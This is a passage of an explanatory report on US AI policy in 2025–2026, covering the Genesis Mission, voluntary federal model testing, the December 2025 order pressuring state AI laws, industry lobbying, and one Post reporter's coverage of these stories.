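The "Manhattan Projects" were only partly realised. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the administration called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). The draft had proposed several projects, all for military technology, whereas the Genesis Mission is a single programme that pools federal computing power and data for scientific research. Officials announced no new money for it, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*, which appears to be a reprint of a Post story. The real Manhattan Project was enormously expensive,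 so without new funding the comparison is mostly a slogan. Large research programmes are often compared to the Manhattan Project, and two groups of officials could easily have chosen the comparison separately.

The industry-led agencies were not created in the form the draft described. Even the July 2025 plan left government a role in safety, and Anthropic praised it for "strengthening safety testing and security coordination" in a statement collected by The American Presidency Project. By late 2026 the federal body for AI safety was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. Industry does not run it, and recent concerns about its independence involve the president's staff. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, the center's officials had been told to report informally to a White House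 office.

Companies still have a good deal of freedom, because federal testing is voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So the draft was wrong about the institution but more accurate about how lightly companies would be regulated.

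Even the good matches don't show that officials used the draft. AFPI's influence is plausible because half a dozen of Trump's Cabinet secretaries had ties to the institute, and the administration quickly adopted policies it had developed on immigration, trade and tax. But the Daily Herald article attributes the White House's approach to AI largely to Sacks, Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. AFPI was only then announcing its own $10 million AI initiative, which focused on workers who might lose their jobs. The simplest explanation for the resemblance is that the 2024 drafters and the 2025 officials wanted similar things and listened to the same investors.

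### Preemption and the order of 11 December 2025

Those investors also wanted to stop states from writing their own AI laws. Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, which is called preemption. An executive order cannot do this alone because it creates no new statute.

Supporters of preemption tried Congress first. In the summer of 2025 the Senate killed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. California went on to pass significant AI laws that autumn, as Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, noted. On 11 December Trump signed an order that put pressure on the states by other means:

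- The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of state laws that it considers onerous.
- States with those laws risk losing some federal funding.

The first two come from a summary in the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), state AI laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, and the order exempts child safety protections from the preemption effort. Trump made state AI laws riskier to pass and to keep, but it is misleading to say he "blocked" them, because a state willing to go to court and risk losing the money could keep enforcing its own.

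Under Biden, the FTC had warned companies that biased algorithms could get them into legal trouble. The order instead treats state laws against algorithmic discrimination as forcing companies to alter "truthful outputs", which it calls deceptive under the FTC's statute. Khan had relied on the same statute to justify investigating OpenAI.

Sacks helped shape the order while critics were attacking the paperwork that let him keep hundreds of technology investments, according to Michigan Public (2025). Two other investors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had started a $100 million political committee to oppose candidates who backed AI laws the two men considered burdensome.

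Trump's populist supporters were on the other side. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Florida governor Ron DeSantis defended the states' right to make AI policy. Accounts differ on how much the populists achieved. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) called their last-minute attempt to shape the order a failure. The Post, as summarised in The New Republic's *MAGA and Silicon Valley Are Battling for Influence in the White House*, reported that the White House had compromised on the draft to win over Republicans. Both accounts could be right if the populists won some exceptions but could not stop the lawsuits or the funding threat.

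The Post obtained a draft of the order in November, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Drafting Executive Order to Limit State AI Laws* (2025), and in December it interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the administration's AI policies. It is unconfirmed whether Zakrzewski wrote any of these stories, because neither summary names a reporter and the Daily Herald's copy has no byline. She may have, since the paper had assigned her to cover technology billionaires' influence on Trump.

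### Her stories from the White House

The June 2026 story with Ian Duncan is the only AI story from her time on the White House team that can be firmly credited to her. No story about Musk or Sacks from this period can be confirmed as hers. She may have written more, since other outlets often leave out the reporters' names when they reprint or summarise the Post's work.

The June order that she and Duncan covered invites companies to show the government new models before release. In May, Trump had indefinitely postponed signing an order on testing advanced models while executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had played key roles in lobbying against it. Fortune described the May version as "a government testing regime", which sounds stronger than the June order. If that description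 is accurate, the lobbying may have weakened the order as well as delayed it.

Sacks had left the White House earlier in the year for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Krishnan was about to leave too, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their push for preemption. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns. Sacks's part in the May postponement suggests that job titles are a poor measure of influence in this White House.

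Zakrzewski's beat now extends well beyond technology. Her latest confirmed story, from August 2026, is not about AI. In *White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt to leave administration*, Zakrzewski (2026) reported that Leavitt would step down at the end of the month to spend more time with her two young children. It is a conventional political story about Leavitt's career, her departure and the unfilled job, published less than three months before the midterm elections.

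Much of it concerns Leavitt's treatment of the press. Under her, the White House took over from the correspondents' association in choosing which journalists join the pool, the small rotating group that follows the president. It reduced access for the Associated Press and Reuters and gave more to outlets and influencers who supported Trump. Zakrzewski wrote that Leavitt had played a highly visible role in Trump's efforts to "erode trust in traditional media reporting". Leavitt had some power over Zakrzewski's own access as a White House correspondent.
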